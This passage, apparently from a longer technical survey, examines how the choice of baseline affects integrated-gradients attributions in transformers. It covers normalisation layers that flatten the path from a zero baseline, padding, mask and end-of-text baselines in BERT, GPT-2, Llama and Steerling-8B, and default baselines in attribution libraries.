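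This is weak evidence against a zero baseline, because De Cao and colleagues did not try a second baseline on the same example, and they say that people cannot judge whether an attribution is faithful to the model. But there is a mathematical reason to share their suspicion.

### Why the output is flat along the path

The two common normalisation layers are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a vector $x$ whose coordinates have mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and mean square $r^2$, they compute

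$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Both layers usually then multiply the result by learned weights, which does not affect the argument.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, normalisation is scale invariant: multiplying $x$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $c$, so the result stays the same. The path from a zero baseline to the text consists of the points $\alpha x$, which are scaled copies of the text's vectors. If a normalisation layer acts directly on these vectors, the rest of the network receives the same numbers at $\alpha = 0.01$ as at $\alpha = 1$. The output is therefore constant along the path except at zero, where the division is undefined.

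Gradient times input inherits the problem. Scale invariance means that $f(cx) = f(x)$ for every $c > 0$. If we differentiate both sides with respect to $c$ and set $c = 1$, we get

$$x\cdot\nabla f(x) = 0.$$

The scores of the coordinates that the layer normalises together must cancel, however strongly the output depends on them.

The function $f(x) = x_1/\|x\|$, which divides the first coordinate by the vector's length, is about the smallest example. At $x = (3, 4)$ the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is

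$$\nabla f = \left(\frac{x_2^2}{\|x\|^3},\; -\frac{x_1x_2}{\|x\|^3}\right) = (0.128,\; -0.096).$$

The products with the input are $3 \times 0.128 = 0.384$ and $4 \times (-0.096) = -0.384$, which sum to 0. With a small $\varepsilon$ added under the square root, the function is 0 at the origin, so completeness requires the scores to sum to 0.6.

Collecting gradients along the path does not repair this. Near the origin, the function goes through the same values within a smaller space, so its gradient is steeper: at $\alpha x$ it is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$. At step $k$ of $m$, each product is therefore $m/k$ times as large as at the input. The average over all the steps multiplies each product by

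$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k} = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m .$$

This factor is 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000, so the two scores grow from ±0.384 to ±1.99 and ±2.87 respectively. Increasing $m$ is the usual remedy for a large approximation error, but here it only makes the scores larger while their sum stays at 0.

### What the small constant changes

Real layers have a positive $\varepsilon$, so the cancellation is slightly incomplete. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how incomplete. They take the gradient-times-input scores of the numbers that enter a LayerNorm, $\mathcal{R}(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and the scores $\mathcal{R}(y_i)$ of the numbers that leave it. Their Proposition 3.2 states that

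$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i).$$

The factor in brackets equals $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the total score passes through the layer. If the variance equalled $\varepsilon$, half would pass through.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) extends the result to integrated gradients. Its Proposition 5 shows that, for a LayerNorm with a zero baseline, attributions computed by summing over a fixed number of steps approach zero as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Every point on the path is a scaled copy of the input, so the gradient-times-input result applies at each step. Each term in the finite sum therefore approaches zero, and so does the total.

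The condition that the number of steps is fixed matters. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the exact integral still satisfies completeness, because the stabilised function climbs continuously from 0 to its final value. It just does so within a tiny interval next to the baseline. In the example, the function along the path is

$$f(\alpha x) = \frac{3\alpha}{\sqrt{25\alpha^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

and most of the rise happens while $25\alpha^2$ is no larger than a few times $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the two terms are equal at $\alpha = 0.0006$. The first of 100 evenly spaced steps falls at $\alpha = 0.01$, well after the rise.

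| Steps, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | Score of coordinate 1 | Score of coordinate 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient times input) | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 1.992 | −1.989 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 2.868 | −2.680 | 0.189 |
| 10,000 | 3.263 | −2.711 | 0.553 |
| Exact integral | 3.311 | −2.711 | 0.600 |

More steps eventually reduce the error, but getting it below 5% takes about 16,000 steps. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, the value in the standard BERT code, it would take about 50 million.

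Even the exact scores are hard to interpret, because they depend on $\varepsilon$, a constant that engineers chose for numerical safety and that has almost no effect on any prediction. If we lower $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-12}$, the scores change from 3.31 and −2.71 to 6.41 and −5.81, but the output at $(3,4)$ stays at 0.6 to six decimal places.

Both papers propose repairing the normalisation layer by treating its denominator as a constant when computing gradients. The model's predictions don't change, but the gradient no longer includes the opposing effect that a small change in $x$ has through the denominator. In the example, the denominator is 5, so the modified gradient is $(0.2, 0)$ and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. However, the scores no longer come from the model's true gradient, and they leave out the second coordinate, even though it affects the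 output by changing the length of $x$.

### Which of BERT's vectors the path scales

BERT passes the sum of each token's word, position and segment vectors directly into a LayerNorm. This could explain why Bastings and colleagues found that gradient times input and zero-baseline integrated gradients were equally good at locating words planted in BERT's training data. This inference depends on which vectors the software scales toward zero, and the paper's term for them, "embedded inputs", has three possible meanings.

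Suppose the software scales the sum of the three vectors. The coordinate scores from the two methods then differ only by the common factor $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. But a token's score is the sum over its coordinates, and LayerNorm normalises exactly those coordinates together, so each token's score would be zero if $\varepsilon$ were. What remains is the remainder in the formula from Ali and colleagues. Let $G_t$ be the gradient-times-input score of token $t$ on the far side of the LayerNorm, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of its summed vector. Before the layer, gradient times input gives the token about $\varepsilon G_t/\sigma_t^2$. Integrated gradients with $m$ steps gives it about

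$$\frac{\varepsilon\, G_t}{\sigma_t^2}\; m^2\left(1 + \frac18 + \frac1{27} + \dots + \frac1{m^3}\right),$$

provided that even the first step lies beyond the steep part of the path. The extra factor, about $1.2\,m^2$, is the same for every token, so the two methods rank the tokens identically.

In practice, rounding may invalidate this argument. If a token's summed vector has a variance of 0.0025 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$, the remainder is four parts in ten billion of $G_t$. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors could easily be larger than the remainder. If they are, both methods would be ranking rounding errors, and their rankings would have no particular reason to agree.

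Software may instead scale the vectors that leave this first LayerNorm. BERT's next normalisation layer acts on the sum of each token's vector and a mixture of information that attention gathers from all the tokens. If the proportions of the mixture stayed fixed, halving every vector would halve this sum, apart from fixed offsets, and the normalisation would undo the change. The scores would then have to total zero over all the tokens, but individual tokens could have large scores of either sign, and the two methods would still rank them in the same order. However, attention sets the proportions using products of pairs of token vectors, which fall to about a quarter when both vectors halve. The proportions therefore shift along the path, and the two methods would agree only approximately.

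In the remaining case, the software scales only the word vectors and adds the position and segment vectors afterwards. The LayerNorm then receives $\alpha w + p$, where $w$ is the word's vector and $p$ is the sum of the other two. The direction of this input turns from $p$ toward $w + p$ as $\alpha$ grows, so the points along the path are no longer scaled copies of one vector. If we take $w = (3, 4)$ and $p = (0, 5)$ and again divide the first coordinate by the length, the output is 0 at the baseline, 0.21 halfway and 0.32 at the input. Completeness requires a sum of 0.316, and twenty steps give 0.305, which is close enough to meet the 5% rule.

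In this arrangement the path is no longer flat, so that reason to expect identical rankings no longer applies. The argument about short vectors also becomes somewhat stronger again, because the position and segment vectors dominate the sum when the word vector is short. The zero baseline then represents a position with no word in it, which is close to what an analyst wants. The benefit depends on the length of $p$ relative to $w$. If $p$ were $(0, 0.05)$, a hundredth of the length of $w$, most of the change would again happen within the first few hundredths of the path.

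Researchers differ in which vectors they scale. Ali and colleagues, in their experiments on film reviews, used the embeddings with positions already added as the input features. Readers therefore can't tell from "zero baseline, BERT" alone whether the path was flat. A zero baseline can also produce a low approximation error in a transformer. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* reports one for BERTAgent, a model that rates how much agency a text expresses.

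### Decoders that also keep the original vector

The autoregressive models behind most chatbots are transformers of a kind called decoders. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example. They add no position vector to the embedding, so nothing like $p$ protects the path from zero. Their protection comes from the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. In Llama and many other decoders, each layer normalises a copy of the stream, computes with the copy and adds the result to the unnormalised original. If $N$ is the normalisation and $A$ the computation in the first layer, the stream after that layer is

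$$h = x + A(N(x)).$$

On the path from zero, this becomes $\alpha x + A(N(\alpha x))$. For RMSNorm, the normalised copy is

$$N(\alpha x) = \frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2r^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

and it behaves differently on the two sides of $\alpha_0 = \sqrt{\varepsilon}/r$. Well below $\alpha_0$, the copy is close to $\alpha x/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Well above it, the copy is close to $x/r$ and hardly changes. From there on, the first layer adds nearly the same vector $a$ at every step, and the stream is about $\alpha x + a$. Its direction changes as $\alpha$ grows, so later normalisation layers do not flatten the path completely.

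A toy decoder shows how this affects integrated gradients. It divides $x = (3, 4)$ by its length, which gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its one layer swaps the two coordinates and multiplies them by 5, which gives $(4, 3)$, and adds the result to the original vector, so the stream becomes $(7, 7)$. The decoder then normalises the stream and outputs the first coordinate, $7/\sqrt{98} = 0.71$. Along the path, once $\alpha$ exceeds $\alpha_0$, the stream is $(4 + 3\alpha,\; 3 + 4\alpha)$, and the output falls gradually from 0.80 to 0.71. At exactly zero, the stabilised output is 0.

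Completeness requires the scores to sum to +0.71. With 20 or 100 steps, they sum to about −0.09, because all the steps fall on the gentle decline and none on the jump from 0 to 0.80. In effect, the calculation starts from a scaled-down copy of the text, which normalisation has already restored to full size when it reaches the first layer. The scores therefore mostly measure the effect of scaling up the unnormalised embedding, and capture little of the difference between having the word and not having it.

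The width of the jump depends on the size of the embeddings. For $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common value in Llama models, $\alpha_0$ is 0.003, and the first of 50 steps is already past the change in the first layer. For $r = 0.02$, a typical size for newly initialised embeddings, $\alpha_0$ is 0.16, and seven of the 50 steps fall below it.

Later layers make the jump much narrower. Near zero, the first normalisation layer multiplies its input by $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 316 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. If $A$ roughly preserves size, the stream is about 316 times larger than the scaled embedding when it reaches the next normalisation, which therefore levels off at an $\alpha$ about 316 times smaller than $\alpha_0$. Each further attention layer can repeat the effect. For $r = 1$, the second layer alone would require more than 100,000 evenly spaced steps.

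The zero vector is a reasonable starting point in such a model. Llama's layers have no additive offsets, so an input of zeros at every position produces zeros in every layer. The final logits and the differences between them are therefore all 0, and the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which exactly satisfies the criterion of maximal uncertainty. This no longer holds if the baseline keeps the start token's embedding. Even with an all-zero baseline, the output departs from the uniform prediction almost immediately along the path, and evenly spaced steps cannot capture the change.

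These equations may also account for the large gradients near zero that Liu and colleagues found in their small Llama model. The part of the gradient that passes through the first normalisation grows like $1/\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is above $\alpha_0$. This part nearly cancels when we sum over a token's coordinates, but they scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, which doesn't allow that cancellation. With 20 steps, the first step contributes 28% of the factor $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/20$, and the last contributes 1.4%.

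The growth affects all tokens alike, so it does not explain why the large gradients were at the first positions. Attention may explain it. When the normalised vectors are very small, their products are close to zero, and each position in the first layer attends evenly to all the tokens it can reach. In a decoder, those are the tokens at its own position and earlier ones. In a three-token text, the first token therefore has a weight of 1 in the average at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/3 at position 3, a total of 1.83. The third token appears only in the last average, with a weight of 0.33. This favours early tokens whatever they mean, but how much it contributed in that model is unknown.

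### Measured errors

Mehri and colleagues measured the error in these sums on seven vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They explained the logit of the predicted class for 100 random images, using a zero baseline and 50 steps. The average error was 6.2 for integrated gradients and 8.3 for gradient times input, whose sum they compared with the logit itself.

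Integrated gradients had a smaller error than gradient times input in six of the seven models, with values between 4.0 and 8.5. The exception was a large CLIP model, where integrated gradients had an error of 8.2 and gradient times input only 1.3. These figures are in logit units, so we cannot compare them with the 5% rule without knowing the logits. Still, an error of several units is large, because a one-unit change in a logit multiplies the odds between two classes by 2.7. Mehri and colleagues attribute the error to numerical instability and cite their proposition to explain why a fixed number of steps cannot avoid it.

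They also ran removal tests, deleting the highest-scoring patches first and recording how quickly accuracy fell. On a scale where higher is better, random scores averaged 25.4, gradient times input 30.7 and integrated gradients 32.1, so using fifty gradients was barely better than using one. Correcting the gradients of the normalisation, attention and activation layers raised gradient times input to 45.1 and took no more computation than a single ordinary gradient.

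They removed the corrections one at a time in one model to see which mattered most, using a related method that sums gradient-times-input scores from every layer. The full set of corrections scored 71.7. The score fell to 65.2 without the attention correction and to 49.9 without the LayerNorm correction, close to the 48.0 of the uncorrected method. This is good evidence that normalisation was the main cause of the problem in that model. How far this applies to text is less certain, because language models differ in their embeddings, $\varepsilon$ and often the type of normalisation.

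An analyst can check a particular language model before computing any gradients by evaluating the output at $\alpha = 0$, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which takes only a few forward passes. In the toy decoder, these outputs are 0, 0.80, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.71. If most of the change comes before $1/m$, the first point at which the software takes a gradient, the scores will not include it, and going from 100 steps to 1,000 will hardly reduce the error.

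## Padding, mask and other placeholder tokens

A placeholder token's embedding has a direction, so it avoids the main problem with the zero vector. Along the path from a nonzero baseline to a word, the vector changes direction as well as length, and a normalisation layer preserves the change in direction. For example, if the network divides a vector's first coordinate by the vector's length, then on the path from $(0, 5)$ to $(3, 4)$ the output rises from 0 at the start to 0.32 at the middle and 0.60 at the end, with no jump near the baseline.

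When the baseline is a placeholder token, the starting point depends on what training did to the token's embedding and on how the network learned to process that token. Both differ between the padding, mask, unknown and end-of-text tokens, and between models that use the same names for these tokens.

### What training does to the padding embedding

Models process texts in batches, and all the texts in a batch need the same number of tokens, so software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Two papers on baselines disagree about whether training changes the padding token's vector. Enguehard calls the vector untrained and writes it as a row of zeros. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that pre-training or fine-tuning may have updated it, which might explain why the model's output was further from zero on padding than on masks. Neither paper supports its claim with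 the model's code.

BERT's padding embedding is not a row of zeros, and training changed it. Google's original code fills the embedding table with random numbers that have a standard deviation of 0.02 and redraws any number more than two standard deviations from zero, so every coordinate starts between −0.04 and 0.04. In the published weights of the uncased base model, the padding embedding begins with −0.010, −0.062 and −0.027. The second coordinate is outside the starting range, so training must have moved it.

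This movement had nothing to do with padding's job as a filler. BERT uses the embedding table twice, once to read tokens and once to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for a masked position. If $h$ is the vector that the model has computed for that position, the score of token $v$ is the dot product $e_v \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $e_v$ is the token's embedding. The gradient of the training loss with respect to $e_v$ on this route is

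$$(p_v - y_v)\,h,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Padding is never the correct token, so every step pushes its embedding slightly away from $h$. The same happens to the spare entries in BERT's vocabulary, which occur in no text at all. The spare entry next to padding begins with −0.012, −0.060 and −0.032, almost the same numbers. The padding embedding looks like that of a token which the model has never seen.

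Both papers are therefore partly right. Pre-training changes the padding embedding, but the model learns nothing about absence from that change, which is what matters for Enguehard's argument. Fine-tuning a classifier does not normally change the padding embedding, because a classifier has no output layer that scores the vocabulary.

The row of zeros probably comes from PyTorch, the framework in which most people now run BERT. When PyTorch creates an embedding layer with a designated padding token, it sets that token's vector to zero and does not update it when the token appears in the input. Loading Google's weights then overwrites the zeros. If someone trains a classifier from scratch with such a layer, and nothing else resets or updates the padding vector, it stays at zero, and a padding baseline is the same as a zero baseline.

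### Hidden and visible padding

The padding embedding learns nothing from the input side because the attention mask hides it. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from all the positions it can see. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + m_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik} + m_k}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a relevance score that the model computes and $m_j$ comes from the attention mask. In Google's code, $m_j$ is 0 for the text and −10,000 for padding. The exponential of a number near −10,000 is zero in computer arithmetic, so no position takes anything from padding. Changing the padding embedding then cannot change the result for the real tokens, and its gradient is zero.

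Suppose a text has three tokens followed by seven padding tokens, and all the relevance scores are equal. Each real token has a weight of 1/3 when the padding is hidden, but only 1/10 when it is visible. Padding then supplies 70% of what each position receives, a situation BERT was not trained to handle.

A padding baseline can't avoid the problem, because integrated gradients explains a single function $F$, so the attention mask has to stay the same along the whole path. If the mask hid the text's positions throughout, the output would not depend on their embeddings and every attribution would be zero. If it hid them only at the baseline, the output would jump as soon as the path left the baseline, and the gradients with respect to the embeddings would not reflect that jump.

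This rules out what may be the most natural baseline for BERT, an input in which all the padding is hidden. The model then receives only the start and end markers, as it would for an empty text, except that the end marker sits further along. An analyst can easily compute the output for an empty text, but integrated gradients has no continuous path from an empty text to a sentence.

Some networks do learn from unmasked padding. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library alibi, trains a small convolutional network on film reviews, each cut or padded to exactly 100 words. The network has no attention mask, so it processes padding like any other word, and training updates padding's 50-number embedding whenever a short review contains it. The network thus learns that padding marks a position with no word. This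 makes padding a better baseline here than in BERT, but an all-padding baseline is still unlike the training data, since most reviews in the dataset are longer than 100 words and none consists entirely of padding.

### The unknown token

A tokenizer uses the unknown token for text that its vocabulary cannot represent, so how often the token appears depends on the vocabulary. The network in Seldon's tutorial has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and every rarer word becomes the unknown token. One test review describes the film as a study of "loneliness", an unknown word and "desperation". Such gaps are common in the reviews the network classifies, so its unknown token has come to represent an unidentified word.

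This is close to what an analyst wants from a baseline. The main drawback is that rare words are not representative of all words. They include many names, misspellings and unusual adjectives, and a classifier can learn to treat their frequency as evidence about the reviewer.

BERT splits rare words into smaller pieces, so it uses the unknown token mainly for characters outside its vocabulary, such as many emoji. For BERT, a row of unknown tokens is therefore more like a string of strange symbols than a text with missing words. GPT-2's tokenizer can break any string into bytes, so it needs no unknown token. Llama 2 has an unknown token but also falls back on bytes, so the token hardly ever occurs in its training text.

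### The case for the mask token

Enguehard and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* both prefer the mask token to padding for BERT. Their argument starts from BERT's pre-training, which selects 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with the mask and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Both are right that the mask, unlike padding, is visible to attention, so training shapes both its embedding and the way later layers respond to it.

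The next premise, that the mask favours no particular word because any word can be behind it, is only partly true. Random selection keeps the mask from standing for a single word or topic. But masks replace words in proportion to their frequency, so a mask stands for "the" far more often than for "superb". Training also does not place the mask at an equal distance from all words, as the discussion of neutrality showed.

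The third premise, that BERT can make sense of a sentence with masks in it, holds if there are few masks. In a 100-token text, pre-training selects 15 tokens and turns about 12 into masks. Google's code fixes the number of selected tokens, so pre-training never produces a text of ordinary length that consists only of masks. For a row of 100 masks to be a suitable baseline, BERT would have to handle about eight times as many masks as a text of that length contains in pre-training.

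Enguehard's own method, which masks one word at a time, is much closer to the model's pre-training. Sentences in one of the film-review datasets average about 25 words, so one mask covers about 4% of the text, less than the 12% masked in pre-training.

With a single mask, the integration is unnecessary. A word's attributions sum to the change in output from masking that word, and running the model twice gives this change exactly, without gradients or integration steps. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a sentence by a common factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the integrals were exact, the method would therefore rank words by how much the output changes when each is masked one at a time.

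### What fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning a classifier on sentences without masks does not push its output for a sequence of mask tokens toward a neutral prediction. The mask embedding receives no updates, while the layers above it change to suit the new task.

BERT's mask token appears in pre-training but not in fine-tuning. Pre-training therefore replaces some of the tokens to be predicted with random tokens and leaves others unchanged, so that the model does not come to rely on seeing a mask. This makes it easier for BERT to move from masked text to ordinary text, but it does not help a classifier trained only on ordinary text to process masks.

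The remedy is to mask random words during fine-tuning as well, so that the classifier learns to predict the label from incomplete sentences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits Madsen and colleagues with this step. The step requires retraining the classifier, so an auditor who wants to explain a model already in use would end up explaining a different one.

A mask also prompts BERT to predict a word, which is different from having no word there. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a plainly positive sentence. Masking it leaves a slot between "was" and "good" that BERT may fill with "very", "so" or "not", so the output is likely to change less. Deletion measures the effect of the word's presence, while masking measures the effect of its identity. The effect of identity is more useful for many purposes, but calling a mask baseline an "absence" baseline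 misdescribes what it measures.

### A mask that training gives a meaning

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, meets several of these objections because of its masked training, in which the masking rate $t$ varies evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all $n$ tokens in a stretch of text with a single rate become masks is

$$\int_0^1 t^n\,dt = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

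The chance that a stretch of text is fully masked depends heavily on its length. In pre-training Steerling-8B, Guide Labs drew a separate masking rate for each block of text. With blocks of 64 tokens, the size in the finished model, about one block in 65 consists entirely of masks. Two neighbouring blocks, or 128 tokens, are both fully masked only once in 4,225 cases. The later training on conversations draws one rate for a whole example, which raises the chance for 128 tokens to one in 129. Fully masked prompts are therefore uncommon for Steerling-8B, but they do occur, whereas they never occur for BERT.

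Guide Labs also kept masking the user's messages while teaching Steerling-8B to follow instructions. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model whose recipe they adapted, masks only the final answer at this stage. A model trained that way sees only complete prompts in its last phase, so it has the same problem as BERT classifiers. Steerling-8B had to learn to answer partly masked prompts, although only errors in the answer counted toward the loss.

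Probability theory gives such a mask a precise meaning. The training loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the true probabilities given whatever text is visible. If $v$ is the visible text, $z$ the hidden text and $y$ the token to predict, these probabilities are

$$p(y \mid v) = \sum_z p(z \mid v)\,p(y \mid v, z).$$

An ideally trained model averages its prediction over every way the masked positions could be filled, weighted by how likely each is in context. This is the conditional form of the typical-input view of missing information. It requires no sampling, but it shares the drawbacks of that view.

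### The formula for Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* computes the score of a token with embedding $x_t$ for an output logit $\ell_y$ as

$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(x_t - e_{\text{mask}}\big)\cdot\nabla\ell_y\!\left(e_{\text{mask}} + \tfrac{s}{S}\,(x_t - e_{\text{mask}})\right),$$

where $e_{\text{mask}}$ is the mask's embedding and $S$ the number of steps. This is the ordinary calculation with a mask baseline. The formula describes the path of one token and does not specify whether the other prompt tokens move at the same time.

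The difference matters because the same paper defines the goal of input attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces a single token. If the other tokens stay fixed, the exact score equals this drop, and masking the token directly is a quicker way to get it. If all the tokens move together, the score can be quite different from the drop.

Suppose a prompt mentions a city twice and either mention is enough for the answer. A simple model of this is $\ell = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where each variable is 0 if its mention is masked and 1 if it is present. Masking one mention leaves $\ell$ at 1, so the paper's definition gives each a score of 0. On the joint path, where $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$, the gradient for each mention is $1 - \alpha$, which averages 1/2, so each scores 0.5. The joint scores better describe the mentions' combined effect, but they don't predict the effect of masking only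 one.

The paper also claims that the path runs through states on which the model was trained. This is true only of the path's two ends, because in training each position held either a whole token or a whole mask, never a blend of the two. The training therefore supports the choice of baseline much more than it supports the points in between. If masked inputs are as close to Steerling-8B's training data as Guide Labs argue, the most direct way to use that is to mask tokens and record the output.

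Guide Labs showed that a model of this size can be trained with masks at every stage. The claim that its attributions are more accurate than those from a zero or padding baseline is inferred from the training procedure. The paper gives an example of input attribution, but its four interpretability metrics all concern a different component, which expresses the model's internal vectors as sums of named concepts. None of them compares a token's score with the effect of masking it. The paper also lists integrated gradients among the methods whose scores may not predict such effects, on the grounds that gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes. This criticism applies less to integrated gradients than to a single gradient, because the method adds up the tiny changes along the whole path, but the example that mentions the city twice shows that its scores can still fail to predict the effect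 of masking.

### Substitutes in autoregressive models

Guide Labs also claim that autoregressive models have no trained baseline, because these models never learned to treat a zero vector or padding as missing information. This is right for a gap in the middle of a text, since next-token training never hides an earlier token and trains the model to continue as if something unknown were there.

The claim is too strong when the whole prompt is missing. Developers usually join many documents into one long stream for training, with an end-of-text token between them. After that token, the model has to predict the opening of an unrelated document, and the preceding text doesn't help. Its output after a single end-of-text token is therefore a trained estimate of what comes next when there is no prompt.

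Integrated gradients cannot use this estimate directly, because a 20-token prompt needs a 20-token baseline. Twenty end-of-text tokens in a row would mark a series of empty documents, and training data contains few of those, if any. We could put one end-of-text token at the front, but we would still have to choose the other 19 tokens.

During instruction training, Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to predict the rows of end-of-text tokens that filled the unused part of the last block in each conversation. When the model generated text, it sometimes placed an end-of-text token in the last position of a block, then another in front of it, and continued until the block contained nothing else. Guide Labs had to forbid the token during generation. For this model, a row of end-of-text tokens is strong evidence that the answer is over, so it is a poor baseline for explaining why the answer continues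 as it does.

For models like GPT-2, Enguehard recommends padding, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* recommends either padding or the zero vector. But GPT-2 has no padding token. Its 50,257 vocabulary entries are 256 bytes, 50,000 longer pieces and the end-of-text token.

Users who need padding for GPT-2 commonly use the end-of-text token, so their "padding baseline" is an end-of-text baseline. Others add a new padding token to the vocabulary. By default, recent versions of Hugging Face Transformers, the library most people use to load these models, initialize a new token's embedding very close to the average of the existing ones. A padding baseline built this way is nearly the same as a vocabulary-mean baseline.

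Recent work has not settled on a substitute. The studies of Llama and Phi-3 models described earlier used zeros, while *DeltaTrace* used the end-of-sequence token, and both have known faults. Calling a baseline "padding" is especially unhelpful for a decoder unless the author also gives the token's ID.

### Software defaults and token number 0

Many published attributions use the software's default baseline. Captum's default is zero for every input tensor. If the analyst gives Captum token IDs and asks for attributions at the embedding layer, zero means token 0, which is padding in BERT. The other common method is to give Captum embeddings. Zero then means the all-zero vector, which is a different baseline because BERT's padding embedding is not zero. A reply on GitHub to a question about BERT equates Captum's default with padding, which is true only for the first method.

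On the route through token numbers, the result depends on which token happens to come first in the vocabulary.

| Model | Token number 0 | Number of the padding token |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | Padding | 0 |
| RoBERTa | Start of text | 1 |
| GPT-2 | Exclamation mark | None |
| Llama 2 | Unknown token | None |
| Steerling-8B | Exclamation mark | 100,277 |

With GPT-2, the default baseline is therefore a row of exclamation marks. This raises no error, and completeness still holds. However, any exclamation mark in the text scores exactly zero because of baseline blindness, and a sentiment classifier may well treat the baseline as an excited review. The alibi library has the same default, and its developer, Seldon, warns users to check that the token number matches the token they want. Converting the baseline's token numbers back into text reveals the mistake.

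Looking up a token by name in the tokenizer is safer but can still return an unintended token. The reply on GitHub shows how to look up the unknown token and repeat it to the length of the text. With GPT-2, the same code returns the ID of the end-of-text token, because the Hugging Face tokenizer uses one token for both roles. With BERT, the repeated token also replaces the start and end markers, which Captum's tutorial keeps.

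ferret, a library for explaining text classifiers, builds its baseline from named tokens: a start token, then padding, then a separator at the end. It makes every position visible to attention. This works for RoBERTa as well as BERT, since the tokenizer supplies the right numbers. GPT-2's tokenizer has no number for these tokens by default, so the construction fails with an error, which is preferable to a row of exclamation marks. When the input is a pair of texts, ferret replaces the separator between them with padding. That separator can then receive a score, while the one at the end always scores zero.

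Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* applies alibi to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its baseline replaces ordinary words with padding but keeps every special token, including the unknown token, and it notes that these special tokens will have zero attribution. In one of its film reviews, an unknown token follows "quite" in the description of a performance. That token gets zero attribution regardless of how it affects the classifier's output.

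The same example pads each text to 256 tokens and uses the text's own attention mask throughout, so the model attends to the padding that replaces words but not to the padding after the end of the text. It also integrates at the output of DistilBERT's embedding layer, after the model has added the position vectors and applied the first normalisation, whereas ferret integrates over the word embeddings before those steps. Even for the same DistilBERT classifier and sentence, the two libraries therefore integrate along different paths from the padding baseline to the text.

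## Average, random and sampled baselines

A placeholder token has a single embedding, whose meaning depends on how the model was trained. An analyst can instead build the baseline from many words, either by averaging their embeddings or by drawing words or whole texts at random. Papers use overlapping names for these baselines, even though the baselines produce different attribution scores.

### Averages of embeddings

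The vocabulary-mean baseline weights every vocabulary entry equally. In BERT, each of the nearly 1,000 spare entries that occur in no text counts as much as "the". An average over the running text of a corpus weights words by frequency instead. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) derives this for a corpus $C$ and a vocabulary $V$:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C} e_t \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{w\in V} p(w)\,e_w \quad\text{as the corpus grows},$$

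where $e$ is an embedding and $p(w)$ is the word's share of the corpus. The paper treats this as a rough approximation because its token vectors vary with context. For input embeddings the approximation is unnecessary, since the model looks up the same vector for "film" every time.

"The average embedding" can therefore mean either the plain average of the word vectors or their average weighted by word frequency. In the earlier toy film classifier, the four words had values of −4, 0, 1 and 3, which give a plain average of 0 and a frequency-weighted average of 0.7. "Film", with a value of 0, gets an attribution of 0 when the baseline is the plain average and −0.7 when it is the weighted average.

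*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses another mean, the average of the vectors in the text itself. It works on a Llama model's internal vectors and measures how much each layer adds to the probability of a token. If this mean were used as an input baseline, it would contain much of the text's content. In the toy classifier, "superb superb film" has a mean of 2 and scores of 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero because the baseline is as positive as the review.

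A vocabulary mean can also be very short. If BERT's 30,522 embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, their mean would be about 1/175 as long as a typical embedding. On the path from that mean to a word embedding at right angles to it, the direction turns 45 degrees, half the total, by $\alpha = 0.006$. The output of a model that normalises word embeddings directly would then change almost as steeply at the start of the path as with a zero baseline. Trained embeddings usually share some direction, which makes the mean longer, so the analyst should compare its length with that of ordinary word embeddings.

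Averaging embeddings does not average the model's outputs. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* measured the output of BERTAgent, a model that rates agency, for four baselines. On long texts, the mean baseline had the highest output of the four, so it was the worst choice under the rule that a baseline's output should be near zero.

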